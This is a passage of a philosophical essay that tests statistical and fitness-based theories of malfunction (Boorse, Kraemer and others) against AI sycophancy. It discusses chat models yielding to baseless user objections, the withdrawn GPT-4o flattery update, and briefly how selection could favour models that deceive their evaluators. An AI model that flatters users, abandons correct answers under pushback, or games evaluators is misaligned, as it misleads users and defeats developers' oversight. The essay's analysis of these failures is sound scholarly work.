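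Most models could still malfunction in some respect. Boorse says that "to the pathologist no one is normal", and in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024) he cites a pathology textbook as evidence that up to half the population has emphysema, usually without symptoms. His theory can allow for widespread disease because it judges each part separately. Many people may have a few damaged air sacs in their lungs even though nearly all air sacs work. Similarly, every chat model might contain a malfunctioning circuit, as long as most circuits of each type work normally.

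### Where to draw the line

Boorse admits that the exact line between low normal function and malfunction is arbitrary. He thinks this rarely matters, since most diseases involve deficits "by any reasonable standard". But as Werkhoven notes in *Health and Reference Classes* (2020), Boorse never specifies how far below average functioning must fall to count as malfunction.

Schwartz calls this the line-drawing problem and argues that no purely statistical rule can solve it. He describes a 70-year-old man whose heart used to push out about 50% of its blood with each beat, a little below the average of 60% but within the normal range. The figure has fallen to 20%, and he is short of breath because fluid is leaking into his lungs. His heart is clearly failing. But if a fifth of men his age had hearts this weak and were just as ill, a rule based on frequency might no longer count any of them as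 having heart failure. The problem also arises in real cases. More than 30% of dogs in some breeds have seriously defective hip joints, and about 16% of people over 85 have dementia of the Alzheimer's type.

The opposite problem arises when everybody is healthy. If performance follows a bell curve, about 2% of the population will always fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. Suppose that chat models kept 99% of their correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The cutoff would be 98.4%, so a model that kept 98% would count as malfunctioning, which is absurd.

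Schwartz's solution is to consider consequences as well as frequency. If a low level of performance has serious consequences, the line moves up to include more cases, and if it has none, the line moves down. A consequence is relevant if it significantly reduces the ability of the organism, or a part of it, to do something that has long been standard in the species, but not merely because somebody dislikes it. Blindness qualifies even in a society where blind people live as long and have as many children as everyone else.

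On this view, the average model in the second half of the example could well be malfunctioning, because losing nearly half its correct answers is a serious consequence. But it is hard to say what has "long been standard" for chat models, which have existed for only a few years. If they have always tended to give way to users, holding firm was never the standard. A critic of sycophancy would do better to appeal to something more general that assistants have done from the start, such as answering factual questions correctly.

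Schramme goes further and argues that statistics only helps us discover the threshold for normal function and does not set it. A resting adult's heart has to pump about five litres of blood a minute because the rest of the body needs that much, and it would still need that much if most hearts pumped less. To apply this to chat models, suppose an assistant has correctly checked ten facts for a report, and the user then disputes each one without giving a reason. A model that keeps each answer with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, keeps all ten only 35% of the time. A model that keeps each answer with a probability of 55% keeps all ten about once in 400 attempts. If the report needs all ten facts to be right, neither model is good enough, however other models perform. But this argument only works once we have decided what the model's steadiness is for.

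We can often distinguish normal function from malfunction more simply in manufactured things. Schwartz gives the example of a cheap printer that is slow and prints at a low resolution compared with others on the market, but is in perfect working order because it performs as its maker planned. The standard comes from the manufacturer's specifications, its advertising and what buyers generally understand they are getting. Chat models are also manufactured, so we may not need to judge them against other models. Judging them by design and use instead would mean giving up the statistical account.

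### Hausman's functional efficiency

*Health and Functional Efficiency* (Hausman 2014) defends a theory close to Boorse's but gives statistics a smaller role. Hausman argues that we need to know what makes one level of efficiency higher than another before we can ask how common a level is. For a given system and goal, he counts one set of capacities in a part as more efficient than another if it makes the system more likely to achieve the goal. This assumes that the other parts are working adequately and that the environment is one in which the part matters, so it would not make sense to compare people's eyes in complete darkness.

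His main example is the thyroid, a gland that helps regulate the body's use of energy. Its function is to produce the right amount of hormone, so both an overactive and an underactive thyroid are inefficient. To judge which is worse, we need to know how the hormones affect the rest of the body, which even a complete table of hormone levels does not show.

This exposes a weakness in the worked example, because the share of correct answers that a model keeps is, like a hormone level, only evidence of efficiency. A model could keep every correct answer by never changing any answer, but it would then keep every wrong one too. Lee's experiments showed that some models become more accurate when users object. If the goal is to give correct answers, an efficient model changes its wrong answers and keeps its correct ones, so a test that measures only one of these can rank models in the wrong order.

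Hausman reads Boorse as using statistics only to find an adequate level of functioning, which is the median level in the class. A part is pathological if it works appreciably worse than that. How much worse it works depends on its efficiency, not on how many members do equally badly, which answers much of Schwartz's criticism. This reading gives a critic of sycophancy little help, because a model at or near the median still does not count as pathological.

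Hausman himself doubts that the median always defines health. If perfect performance is "readily attainable", as with teeth free of decay, he thinks it sets the standard even when it is fairly rare. He also counts a level of functioning as pathological, however common, if it seriously threatens a system's goals compared with what is readily attainable. On his view, whether ordinary sycophancy is a malfunction therefore depends partly on how easily developers could avoid it. The one model in Huang and Zhang's test whose moral verdicts never changed under pushback shows that steadiness is possible, but not that it is readily attainable or that a model can have it without becoming stubborn.

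### Which goal

Applying the statistical account to AI requires a goal to replace survival and reproduction. Possible replacements, such as a model's staying in service, have their own difficulties, but the choice clearly matters a great deal.

If the goal is to inform users accurately, giving way to a baseless objection typically works against it, so giving way cannot be a function. If the goal is to win users' approval, giving way might be a function, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic replies. But then a model that flatters people much less than its rivals do would be malfunctioning. Few people would accept this, which suggests that they do not think an assistant's purpose is to win approval.

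Hausman handles conflicting goals by specifying which system each one belongs to. The blood vessels in a tumour may feed it very well while helping to kill the patient, so they function well relative to the tumour and badly relative to the person. Similarly, a tendency to agree may help a model score well in preference training efficiently, while making it a worse assistant. Both claims can be true, but we can't infer from either what the model as a whole is supposed to do.

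Hausman thinks natural selection settles which of an organism's goals comes first. The overall goal is to pass on genes, and "selection, not any human evaluative commitment" sets it. It is less obvious what could set a chat model's overall goal. For Hausman, a system has a goal only if its structure makes it persist in pursuing that goal. A boulder rolling downhill does not have one, because only gravity and the slope keep it moving. Preference training arguably does, because it is set up to keep adjusting a model towards higher scores. A finished model working through a long task may also have a goal, but that goal is usually whatever the user has just asked for.

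### Which reference class

The verdict on a model also depends on which group we compare it with. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, the seventeen-model study described earlier, gives average sycophancy rates for five model families. Suppose a model is sycophantic 35% of the time on the same test.

| Reference class | Typical rate of sycophancy | Is a model at 35% malfunctioning? |
|---|---|---|
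| Alibaba's Qwen models | 35% | No, it is exactly typical |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 12% | Probably, unless these models vary widely |
| All five families | About 26%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points | No, since the limit is just under 50% |
| Models of one generation | Depends on the generation | Depends on when it came out |
| All possible chat models | Undefined | No answer |

The figures for all five families are rough, because each family's average stands in for a single model, but no family exceeds the limit, including Mistral at 40%.

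Comparing models within a generation looks like the closest match to medicine, which compares people with others of their age and so counts menopause as normal at 50 but not at 30. But human bodies change as they age, whereas a model's weights stay the same unless somebody retrains it. If newer models become less sycophantic, it is unclear why an old model still in use should be judged against its own generation.

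The class of all possible models has no typical member until someone decides how much weight to give each kind of model. The class includes models that agree with everything, models that dispute everything, and countless others in between.

Boorse's phrase "uniform functional design" is supposed to pick out the right reference class. It gives some reason to separate chat assistants from base models, despite their similar structure, but it is less helpful within the class of assistants. A companion app and a research tool might run on the same model, and whether they share a functional design depends on what each is for, which is what we wanted to use the theory to determine.

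Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy*, raises a related objection to Boorse's medical theory. If we compared people with diabetes only with one another, high blood sugar would be typical and would therefore count as healthy. We obviously should not use that reference class, but Boorse cannot reject it on the ground that its members are ill, because he uses reference classes to define illness. Since he claims that his account rests on facts and not on values, he has to show that facts determine which classes are appropriate.

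Wiśniewski tried to supply such facts in *A note on being healthy*. Roughly, he proposed excluding any class whose defining feature harms its members' prospects of survival or reproduction, compared with the species as a whole. Kingma replied that this rule is too easy to get around. Diabetes harms people's prospects, so the rule excludes the class "people with diabetes". But glucose in the urine is only a sign of the disease and does no harm itself, so the rule allows the class "people with glucose in their urine", which includes many of the same people.

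The same trick works with chat models. Someone who blames sycophancy on user ratings will object to comparing a model only with others trained on user ratings, because the standard would then include the suspected cause of the fault. But the group "models with a thumbs-up button" might include much the same models, and the button itself does no harm.

*A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* states her charge more generally, as the claim that values enter when we justify one way of measuring dysfunction over others. A defender of Boorse can reply that values may influence which question we ask without influencing the answer. We might compare a ten-year-old's height with that of other ten-year-olds or with that of adults, depending on what we want to know, but it is still a fact whether the child is tall for a ten-year-old.

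This seems right, but it makes verdicts relative to a reference class. A model might be normal for a Qwen model and abnormal for a GPT model, with no further fact about whether it is malfunctioning. This is less of a problem for Hausman than for Boorse, because Hausman thinks comparisons of efficiency matter more than the line between health and disease. We can say that one model is better than another at informing people without choosing a reference class. But the argument from prevalence needs one, so anyone who uses it must explain why they compare a model with the assistants now on the market rather than with some better or worse group.

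### Catalogues of AI disorders

Some researchers describe AI systems' failings in medical terms. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a new discipline with its own anatomy, diagnostics and therapeutics, and calls sycophancy a "behavioral pathology". Its companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), presents twenty case reports in a standard format. A catalogue of disorders needs some idea of health to compare them with, and *M-CARE* uses several.

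For the GPT-4o update, the baseline is the same model before the update. In other cases it is the model without any special instructions. For example, Mistral 7B, a small open model, talked about governance in 16.8% of its utterances by default and in 15.7% when playing a merchant. Jeong calls this the Muzzle Effect and lists it as a mild "override pathology". But taking on a role naturally changes what a model talks about, and it is hard to see what is unhealthy about such a small change.

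The best-controlled case has the same baseline. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or betray the other. With no special instructions, they cooperated about 95% of the time. When Jeong instructed one copy to win and be aggressive, and the other to be careful and never lose, cooperation fell to about 20%. Both copies were arguably doing as they were told. Jeong treats the change as harmful mainly because mutual betrayal earned the pair two points a round, compared with six for mutual cooperation. That reason concerns results and does not depend on the model's default behaviour.

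Other cases rely on results from the start. One agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days, never asked what any of them meant, and interpreted only 54% of them correctly. Jeong diagnoses "Clarification Aversion Syndrome" because asking would have taken an estimated 35 minutes, while the mistakes took up 136 minutes of the agent's time and 51 of its user's. Sycophancy in medical conversations is judged against the correct diagnosis, so a model that agrees with a wrong one has the disorder.

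None of these baselines is statistical in Boorse's sense. The entry on medical sycophancy covers "multiple LLMs", and its diagnosis would be the same if every model on the market behaved this way. *M-CARE* therefore cannot show that sycophancy is a malfunction on the statistical account. It does show that people who diagnose AI systems use other standards, such as accuracy, harm to the user and how the system behaved before.

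There are also reasons to be cautious about the catalogue. Eight of the twenty cases come from a single agent's reports about its own behaviour, and one research group documented all of them. Jeong attributes a whole category of disorders, including sycophancy, to preference training, which fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' results. The medical model may also be less well founded for behaviour than for organs. Boorse deliberately left mental health out of *Health as a Theoretical Concept* because applying the vocabulary of health to psychology was controversial.

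The GPT-4o case shows how much can depend on the baseline. Jeong says the model was not pathologically sycophantic before the update, but OpenAI's account implies that it already had some tendency to flatter. Jeong's introduction also raises the possibility that other models have the same condition in a milder form that nobody has yet acted on. If they do, comparing GPT-4o with its previous version can show that the update made it worse, but not that the previous version was healthy.

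## The epidemic objection and the replies to it

A standard based on a population changes when the population does. In the worked example above, a malfunctioning chat model came to count as normal without changing, because developers added worse models to the population. The epidemic objection is that no acceptable theory of function can produce this kind of result. Philosophers of biology have argued over whether that is right for about forty years.

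### The objection

Karen Neander, who helped to found the selected-effect account, gave the objection its best-known form. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A condition that stops a part from working properly can spread to nearly every member of a species.
2. On the statistical account, a part malfunctions only if it works less well than is typical in its reference class.
3. Once nearly everyone has the condition, working badly is typical.
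4. So on the statistical account, people with the condition no longer have a malfunction.
5. But none of them has got better.
6. So the statistical account is wrong about what a malfunction is.

A defender could accept the first five steps and reject the last. A child can stop being the tallest in a class without shrinking, because a taller child joins. If "malfunctioning" is a comparison like "tallest", people can likewise stop malfunctioning without recovering. But we expect a malfunction to explain things, such as why somebody keeps walking into doors, and that explanation does not depend on how many other people do the same. If malfunction were only a comparison, blindness would also stop being a malfunction if everyone who can see were blinded.

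An epidemic could remove a part's function as well as lower the threshold for malfunction. Boorse defines a part's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction, so if nearly all eyes permanently stopped seeing, seeing would no longer be their function. A theory might therefore correct the threshold and still not count seeing as the function of eyes.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, also argues that theories that define function by what things can currently do have trouble with things that don't work, such as a broken can opener. Defenders of these theories often reply that the typical can opener does work. Millikan answers that some things typically fail. Most mating displays may well attract no mate, and most distraction displays, in which an animal tries to draw a predator's attention away, may well fail too.

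The statistical account can handle these examples. Boorse requires only that a trait make its bearers more likely to survive or reproduce than those without it. Suppose a male's display wins over one female in ten and he courts twenty. His chance of mating at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Most displays fail, but displaying still greatly improves the typical male's chances.

Another of Millikan's examples is harder to answer. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not while it is under water or after it has swallowed cyanide, so we have to say which conditions are normal. Suppose they are the conditions mice are in on average. If somebody then threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the normal conditions for a mouse would be those of space. Amos's main disposition under normal conditions would then be to explode, even though he was still safe on Earth. Here the epidemic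 affects the surroundings of most mice rather than their organs, and it changes what is normal for Amos without changing Amos himself.

### Tooth decay, universal blindness and ageing

Boorse himself raised the problem of universal disease. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, he notes that medicine counts tooth decay, lung irritation and atherosclerosis (fatty deposits in the arteries) as diseases even though they are nearly universal. Doctors are evidently "prepared to view the entire reference class as functioning abnormally". Boorse lists this as an anomaly for his theory, and Hausman says Boorse has always treated such conditions as exceptional.

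The epidemic objection requires a part that works worse in nearly everyone, so a microbe that everybody carries is not a counterexample to the statistical account. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, colonises the human gut within hours of birth, but most strains rarely make anyone ill. Stoellger (2023), in *Why It (Also) Matters What Infectious Disease Epidemiologists Call “Disease”*, complains that philosophers often confuse an infectious agent with the illness it can cause. Stoellger also argues that people who can pass on an infection have a disease even if they have no symptoms, but that is a separate complaint, because it would apply even if there were only one such carrier.

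Tooth decay is a weak example for the objection because Boorse judges each part of the body separately, down to quite small regions. Most adults have decay somewhere, but any given spot on a tooth is usually sound, so a cavity is still below the standard for its location. Boorse compares decay to vitiligo, a loss of pigment in patches of skin. His definition fails only when everyone has the same disease in the same place.

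This defence works only if cavities happen to form in different places in different people. Decay tends to start in the grooves of the back teeth, and a worse diet could give most adults a cavity in the same groove of the same molar. That cavity would then be normal, while an identical one in a front tooth would be a disease. The defence also fails for conditions that affect a whole organ evenly, such as the lung irritation that polluted air may cause. Boorse concedes that the defence is, "if not sophistical, inadequate" as an explanation of why medicine accepts universal diseases.

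A hypothetical case of universal blindness avoids these complications. Nearly everyone loses their sight, in both eyes and to the same extent, so there is no healthy location to compare with. The cause could be a virus or a harmful mutation that has spread through the population. Most people would say that in either case something is wrong with everybody's eyes.

Ageing is a real case, but opinions about it are less clear. Arteries thicken with age, and the prostate commonly enlarges in old men. Boorse compares people only with others of the same age and sex, so changes typical of old age count as normal. He cannot compare everyone with adults in their prime, because a baby who cannot walk would then count as malfunctioning. But doctors treat some typical changes of old age as diseases, and Boorse counts the enlarged prostate as a universal disease.

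### Limitations caused by environmental agents

Boorse's first repair was the clause that limits on a functional ability caused by environmental agents also count as diseases. He reasoned that normality lies in the nature of a species, so to find out how a species is designed, we should ignore damage from outside and count only the organism's own limits. Under this clause, city dwellers with irritated lungs have a disease even if everyone's lungs are irritated.

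This clause counts universal blindness as a disease if a virus causes it but not if a mutation does, even though people's eyes would be equally useless in both cases. It also doesn't cover ageing, to the extent that ageing has internal causes. Boorse himself describes the difference between external and internal causes as one of degree, so many conditions will have no clear classification.

The new clause also covers too much, because it sets no minimum size for a limitation. A guitarist's calluses are an internal state caused by the strings, and they make the fingertips slightly less sensitive, so the clause, read literally, makes them a disease. Boorse could exclude small limitations, but he would then have to say how large a limitation must be to count. He could no longer decide this by what is typical, because the clause is meant for cases where the typical person has the limitation.

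Boorse kept the clause in 1997, but the argument has continued. Stoellger, who cites Boorse's 2014 version, describes the theory simply as comparing functional ability with a reference class. He lists universal and common diseases among the standard counterexamples because they may qualify as normal under a theory that relies on frequency.

### A comparison over a longer period

Boorse gave a more general reply in his 2002 essay *A Rebuttal on Functions*. He said that what is typical of a species is what has been typical over a long stretch of its history, rather than what is typical now. His 1977 paper had hinted at this by loosely describing diseases as failures to get as far as the rest of the species "has been for millennia", although its formal definition did not mention any period of time.

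On this view, if everyone went blind next year, whatever the cause, they would all have a malfunction, because nearly all the humans in the comparison could see. The reply also deals with Amos, since mice have spent almost all of their history on Earth.

It is unclear how long the period has to be. Tooth decay was fairly uncommon among most hunter-gatherers and became much more common after people took up farming, roughly ten thousand years ago. Sound teeth are therefore unusual over the last century but may well be typical over the last hundred thousand years. Anyone who wants widespread decay to count as a disease will prefer the longer period, but too long a period would include abilities that nobody thinks we should have. Our remote ancestors could make their own vitamin C, for example, and Boorse holds that a healthy person has to make insulin but not vitamin C. He can exclude those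 ancestors because they belonged to other species, but one species turns into another gradually, so this gives no exact starting date.

A vague boundary may be tolerable, since biology has many. The more serious problem is that under any boundary, vague or not, a widespread malfunction that lasts long enough will eventually count as normal. Suppose that an ability is typical if more than half of the people who lived in the last thousand years had it, and that the population stays the same size. If everyone went blind, their blindness would stop counting as a malfunction after about five hundred years. Someone born blind shortly before then would have defective eyes, but their grandchildren's eyes would count as normal despite being just as blind.

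Critics can also ask why someone who agrees to look at the past should only count cases there. Millikan thinks that normal conditions for a mouse are, roughly, those in which mice's dispositions "actually aided survival". This is a claim about what caused mice to survive, and it leads towards the selected-effect account that she and Neander defend. That account also has the problem of specifying a period. *A Domino Theory of Disease* defines a trait's function as an effect that raised the fitness of the organism's ancestors "in recent evolutionary history", and we can ask how recent that has to be. But defenders of the selected-effect account can choose a period because selection was at work in it, while Boorse needs some other reason for his choice.

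### Contribution to survival and reproduction

Another reply appeals to the goals in Boorse's theory, survival and reproduction. A function has to contribute to at least one of them, and blindness does not become more useful by becoming common. If everyone were blind, people would still have trouble finding food and avoiding danger, and a person whose sight returned would have a great advantage. On this fitness-based reply, universal blindness is a malfunction because it removes a contribution that working eyes would make.

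The reply is promising, but we have to measure fitness by how much a working eye would improve its owner's chances of surviving and reproducing, with other things held fixed. Comparing people with their neighbours would not work, because nobody is at a disadvantage when everyone is equally blind. Comparing the average number of surviving children before and after the epidemic would not work either, because in any population of stable size, each couple leaves on average two children who grow up and have children of their own. If blindness cut the human population to a tenth of its size and the population then held steady, the average would return to two even though nobody could see.

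Total reproductive success is also the wrong measure because, as *Health as a Theoretical Concept* points out, parents do not become healthier with each additional child. The relevant measure is the contribution of one part, such as the eye.

The more serious difficulty is that many abilities we lack would also help us. People who could see in the dark like cats would presumably have fewer accidents at night, and people who could regrow a lost arm would be better off. Boorse observes that an inability to smell carbon monoxide probably kills more people each year than partial colour blindness does, but only colour blindness is a disease. If failing to make a useful contribution were enough for malfunction, we would all be malfunctioning in many ways.

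Anyone who gives a fitness-based reply still has to explain why human eyes are supposed to see by day but not in the dark. The obvious answer is that human eyes have typically seen by day and never in the dark. But that answer relies on typicality again, so they must again choose the period over which to judge what is typical. Fitness can be used to identify which effects of a part are worth having, but not which of these the part is supposed to produce.

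### Kraemer's statistical theory

Daniel Kraemer's *Statistical Theories of Functions and the Problem of Epidemic Disease* (2013) presents a new statistical theory that combines fitness with statistics. He says it can deal with both epidemic and universal diseases. The theory covers "normative" functions, meaning functions that a trait can fail to perform. Kraemer distinguishes malfunction from disease because he thinks disease also seems to involve harm.

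Kraemer uses "fitness" to mean inclusive fitness, which counts a trait's effect on the reproduction of an organism's relatives as well as on its own, and gives more weight to closer relatives. A grandmother who helps to feed her grandchildren raises her inclusive fitness even though she will have no more children. This definition is useful in cases of ageing because it allows that a woman's eyes and hands may still contribute to reproduction after the menopause, when none of her organs could do so if we counted only her own future children.

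Kraemer then defines a trait's normal functional range as all effects within two standard deviations of the trait's mean effect in a reference class. The lower limit of this range is about where Schwartz understood Boorse's theory to set it.

His main medical example is Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-producing cells die in the substantia nigra, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Some of these cells also die in normal ageing, so a theory of function has to distinguish the disease from the milder loss common in older people. A statistical theory can do this by classing a patient's loss as disease when it takes them outside the normal range.

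Kraemer assumes that motor function depends linearly on the number of these cells, though he allows that this may not be entirely accurate. If *x* is the number of cells and *y* = *a* + *bx* is how well a person can move, with *b* positive, then someone two standard deviations below the mean in *x* is also two standard deviations below it in *y*, so we can draw conclusions about movement from cell counts. But suppose the brain compensates for early losses, so that movement stays normal until half the cells have gone. Someone who has lost a third of them may then be far outside the normal range for cells but well inside it for movement, so a theory about a trait's effects has to be applied to movement rather than to cell counts.

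A normal range does not by itself answer the epidemic objection. If the reference class contains only people living through the epidemic, their poor performance determines the mean, as it did in Boorse's account. The reference class has to include people from outside the epidemic to avoid this.

Kraemer does look beyond the present state of a population. He holds that a trait keeps its function in a generation that never has occasion to use it, as long as the trait would typically have performed that function if the occasion had come. If everyone lived in total darkness for three generations, their eyes would still have the function of seeing, because they would have worked if somebody had turned on a light. Universal blindness is different, since blind eyes would not see even in good light.

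Now suppose that the reference class covers many generations. Let working eyes score *H* and blind eyes score *L*, ignore smaller differences between people, and let *q* be the share of the class that is blind. The mean is *H* − *q*(*H* − *L*), and the standard deviation is (*H* − *L*)√(*q*(1 − *q*)). Blind eyes fall below the normal range when

*H* − *q*(*H* − *L*) − 2(*H* − *L*)√(*q*(1 − *q*)) > *L*.

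Subtracting *L* from both sides and dividing by (*H* − *L*) gives 1 − *q* > 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)). This is true exactly when *q* is below one fifth, the same limit that Cantelli's inequality gave earlier.

If the class covers the last forty generations, or about a thousand years, universal blindness is therefore a malfunction for seven generations. In the eighth, the blind make up a fifth of the class, and their eyes are just within the normal range. The severity of the condition makes no difference, because *H* − *L* cancels out. Universal blindness would enter the normal range as quickly as a slight universal blurring of sight.

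The result also depends on giving each generation the same weight. If we weighted each person equally, and every generation were a third larger than the one before, the latest generation would make up about a quarter of the whole class. Universal blindness would then be within the normal range in the first generation it affected, even though the previous thirty-nine generations could see. Anyone who relies on this reply should weight generations equally, but it would be good to have a reason for this besides getting the right answer.

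A range based on past generations improves on one based only on the present, and it handles a sudden epidemic well. But it does not show that a universal condition can remain a malfunction indefinitely.

### Appropriate rates in appropriate situations

In *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations* (2014), Garson and Piccinini revise Boorse's theory so that malfunction depends less on frequency. They were responding to a problem Kingma raised in 2010. A healthy heart beats more slowly in a sleeping person than in a runner, so we should compare a part with what is typical in the same situation. But having taken a large overdose of paracetamol is also a situation, and the typical liver in that situation is failing. A failing liver would then count as working normally. This is much like the epidemic objection, except that the problem arises even if only one person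 is ill.

Boorse had said little about situations. Which occasions are suitable for performing a function is, for him, an empirical fact about the reference class. Garson and Piccinini replace this with four claims:

1. A trait's functions are its non-negligible contributions to survival or inclusive fitness.
2. The appropriate situations for performing a function are the typical situations in which the trait makes such a contribution.
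3. An appropriate rate is one that makes an adequate contribution in those situations.
4. A dysfunction is an inability to perform a function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations.

The second claim lets them answer Kingma. An overdose is not one of the typical situations in which livers help people survive, so what livers usually do after one does not set the standard. The claim also helps them answer Amos, because a mouse's dispositions contribute nothing in outer space, however many mice are there.

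The first claim used to be closer to Boorse's view. An earlier draft, as described in the blog post *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011), defined functions as "typical contributions to survival or reproduction". The published version requires only that the contributions be non-negligible. It can therefore accommodate traits that usually fail, such as Millikan's mating displays, because a contribution can be non-negligible without being typical.

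The third claim matters most for the epidemic objection, because a rate can be typical without being adequate. Suppose everyone's heart came to pump only half as much blood as the body needs. Hearts would still make a non-negligible contribution, since people would die at once without them, but it would not be adequate. Everyone would have a dysfunction for as long as their hearts stayed that weak. This reasoning is close to Schramme's view that the needs of the rest of the body set the threshold for normal function, and it doesn't require a comparison with earlier generations.

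Universal blindness is a harder case for this theory than universal heart trouble, which is odd because a complete loss is worse than an impairment. Blind eyes don't help anyone see their way around. If only present contributions count, then seeing would not be a function of anyone's eyes, and blind eyes would not be malfunctioning. The theory can also count past contributions, but its defenders would then have to specify how far back those can be.

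It is also unclear what makes a contribution adequate. If a contribution is adequate whenever the organism survives and reproduces, then people who lived and raised families in a blind world would have adequate eyes. If adequacy requires the contribution that eyes have usually made, the theory depends on frequency again. One reader of the blog post thought that "appropriate" was in some way normative. Garson and Piccinini can reply that they define the word by contributions to survival and fitness, but the same doubt then applies to "adequate". The body's need for oxygen gives a fairly definite answer for the heart, but no answer is as obvious for eyesight, which people can partly replace with canes, dogs and the help of others.

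### Sudden, permanent and original conditions

The epidemic objection refutes a statistical theory based only on the present population, but a sudden epidemic is not a counterexample to a theory that includes earlier generations. If everyone went blind tomorrow, we could say that their eyes were malfunctioning because human eyes have typically helped people to survive by seeing, and these eyes can't see. However, this theory implies that two people with identical bodies and identical neighbours could differ in whether their eyes malfunction, because of what happened centuries ago. Boorse can accept this implication more easily than some of his allies, who regard independence from history as one of the main attractions of a statistical account.

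If everyone is permanently blind, any finite comparison period will eventually include only blind people, and blindness will then be normal. But this is not always the wrong result. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a small fish, live in rivers and see well, while others have lived in dark caves for so long that they have lost their eyes. Few biologists would call every cave fish diseased. At some point their blindness stopped being a defect, although no fish recovered its sight. Step 5 of the objection, that nobody has got better, is therefore not enough to show that a malfunction has persisted.

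The cave example seems to depend on sight no longer being useful there. If humans lived in daylight but were blind, sight would still help anyone who had it, even after ten thousand years. The objection is strongest in this daylight case. A theory that relies on a comparison period has to call these people's eyes normal. A theory that relies only on what would help them can call their eyes defective, but it must also call our eyes defective for not seeing in the dark. A statistical theorist could reply that after ten thousand years, sight would be for humans what night vision is for us now, a useful ability that other animals have. This reply is consistent, and some people may find it acceptable, but it gives up the intuition behind the objection, that a malfunction cannot stop being one merely because it has lasted a long time and everybody has it.

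The objection is doubtful for a condition that has been universal from the beginning. No human has ever regrown an arm, and we don't think of this as a malfunction. To construct a counterexample, we would have to describe an organ that has never worked in any member of the species and explain what makes it *supposed* to work. Past selection for the organ's effect can't explain this, because an effect has to occur before selection can favour it. In biology, then, such conditions give no reason to prefer the selected-effect account to the statistical one.

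Ageing falls between these cases. Old people have always had thickened arteries, so a comparison over a longer period changes nothing, but the same arteries worked better when those people were young. Thickened arteries are normal if we compare eighty-year-olds with one another, but malfunctioning if we compare them with younger adults. By the second comparison, the ovaries of every woman after the menopause are malfunctioning too. Neither comparison matches medical practice, which treats the arteries as diseased and the menopause as a normal stage of life. To draw this line, the statistical account would need something besides frequency, such as the harm that thickened arteries do to the rest of the body.

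## What fitness could mean for an AI system

Two replies to the epidemic objection seem the easiest to apply to AI. One compares a part with how such parts have worked over a long history, and the other depends on whether the condition lowers fitness. The historical comparison reveals very little about sycophancy, and the fitness reply may imply that sycophancy is normal function, which is the opposite of what defenders of that reply want to show.

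### No healthy past

If everyone went blind tomorrow, we could tell that their eyes were malfunctioning by comparing them with those of thousands of earlier generations. Chat models have been widely available only since late 2022, and that same year Perez and colleagues reported that dialogue models echoed their users' opinions. As far as anyone can tell, the typical chat model has always been sycophantic, which makes sycophancy more like our inability to regrow an arm than like an epidemic of blindness.

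A critic might look for healthy ancestors elsewhere. One possibility is base models, but those that Yang and colleagues tested already tended to echo users' opinions, and a base model is more like a chat model's embryo than its ancestor. Another is everything people have ever consulted for facts, such as encyclopaedias, whose entries stay the same when a reader objects. This would give chat models a history of several centuries, but we would have to explain why they belong with encyclopaedias and not with, say, polite dinner guests, and that depends on what chat models are for.

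The word "ancestor" fits AI systems badly. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers borrow freely from one another and may redesign a system from scratch, whereas organisms typically inherit their traits from one or two parents and change in small steps. A new model may be based more on a competitor's methods than on the older model it is named after.

Turnover is also fast. Suppose that a new generation of models appears every four months, and that we compare each with all the generations of the last two years. If a fault began to affect every new model, it would be present in a sixth of the comparison class at first and a third four months later. On Kraemer's definition of the normal range, such a fault becomes normal once it is present in a fifth of the class, so it would stop being a malfunction in its second generation.

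### Three candidates for fitness

The fitness-based reply does not require an earlier period in which the systems were healthy. But chat models do not literally survive or reproduce, so applying the reply to them requires a substitute for survival and reproduction.

The usual test of whether evolutionary ideas apply is a set of three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which Boudry and Friederich set out: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions don't require DNA. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) argues that AI systems increasingly meet them. Models replicate when companies deploy more copies or train new models on their outputs, they vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention.

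*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) simply matches biological fitness with an AI system's performance. This is too vague here, because a flattering reply may perform well with one judge and badly with another. At least three different things could count as a model's fitness:

| Kind of fitness | What varies | Who does the retaining |
|---|---|---|
| Retention: the developer keeps a version and releases it | Candidate versions within one company | The company's staff, relying on tests and trial users |
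| Adoption: people use the model and pay for it | Rival products on the market | Users, and firms that buy for their employees |
| Imitation: later models copy it | Habits of reply that one model can pass to another | Developers who train new models on its outputs |

In every row, people determine what is retained. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a "breeder" scenario, as opposed to an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry and Friederich compare it to the domestication of animals, and note that Darwin thought much domestication was unconscious. People who keep the animals they like best may change a breed without meaning to, and users who press a thumbs-up button may change a chat model in the same way.

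Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes retention precise by defining a program's fitness as the amount of computing power that people choose to give its descendants. His model concerns AI systems that design their own successors, but one result is relevant here. If skill at deceiving evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real capability, selection favours deception and capability together. Selection would favour flattery in the same way if staff or trial users rated a flattering model more highly than its answers deserved.

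The GPT-4o update shows that sycophancy can help or hurt a version's chances of retention. OpenAI released the update partly because trial users seemed to like it, then withdrew it because of the flattery. Obvious sycophancy therefore probably lowers a version's chances, while a milder form that pleases trial users and escapes the developer's tests may raise them. Harris suggests basing retention on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgment. This would stop evaluators from rewarding flattery, though sycophancy could still arise as a side effect, as it seems to have done in OLMo 3.

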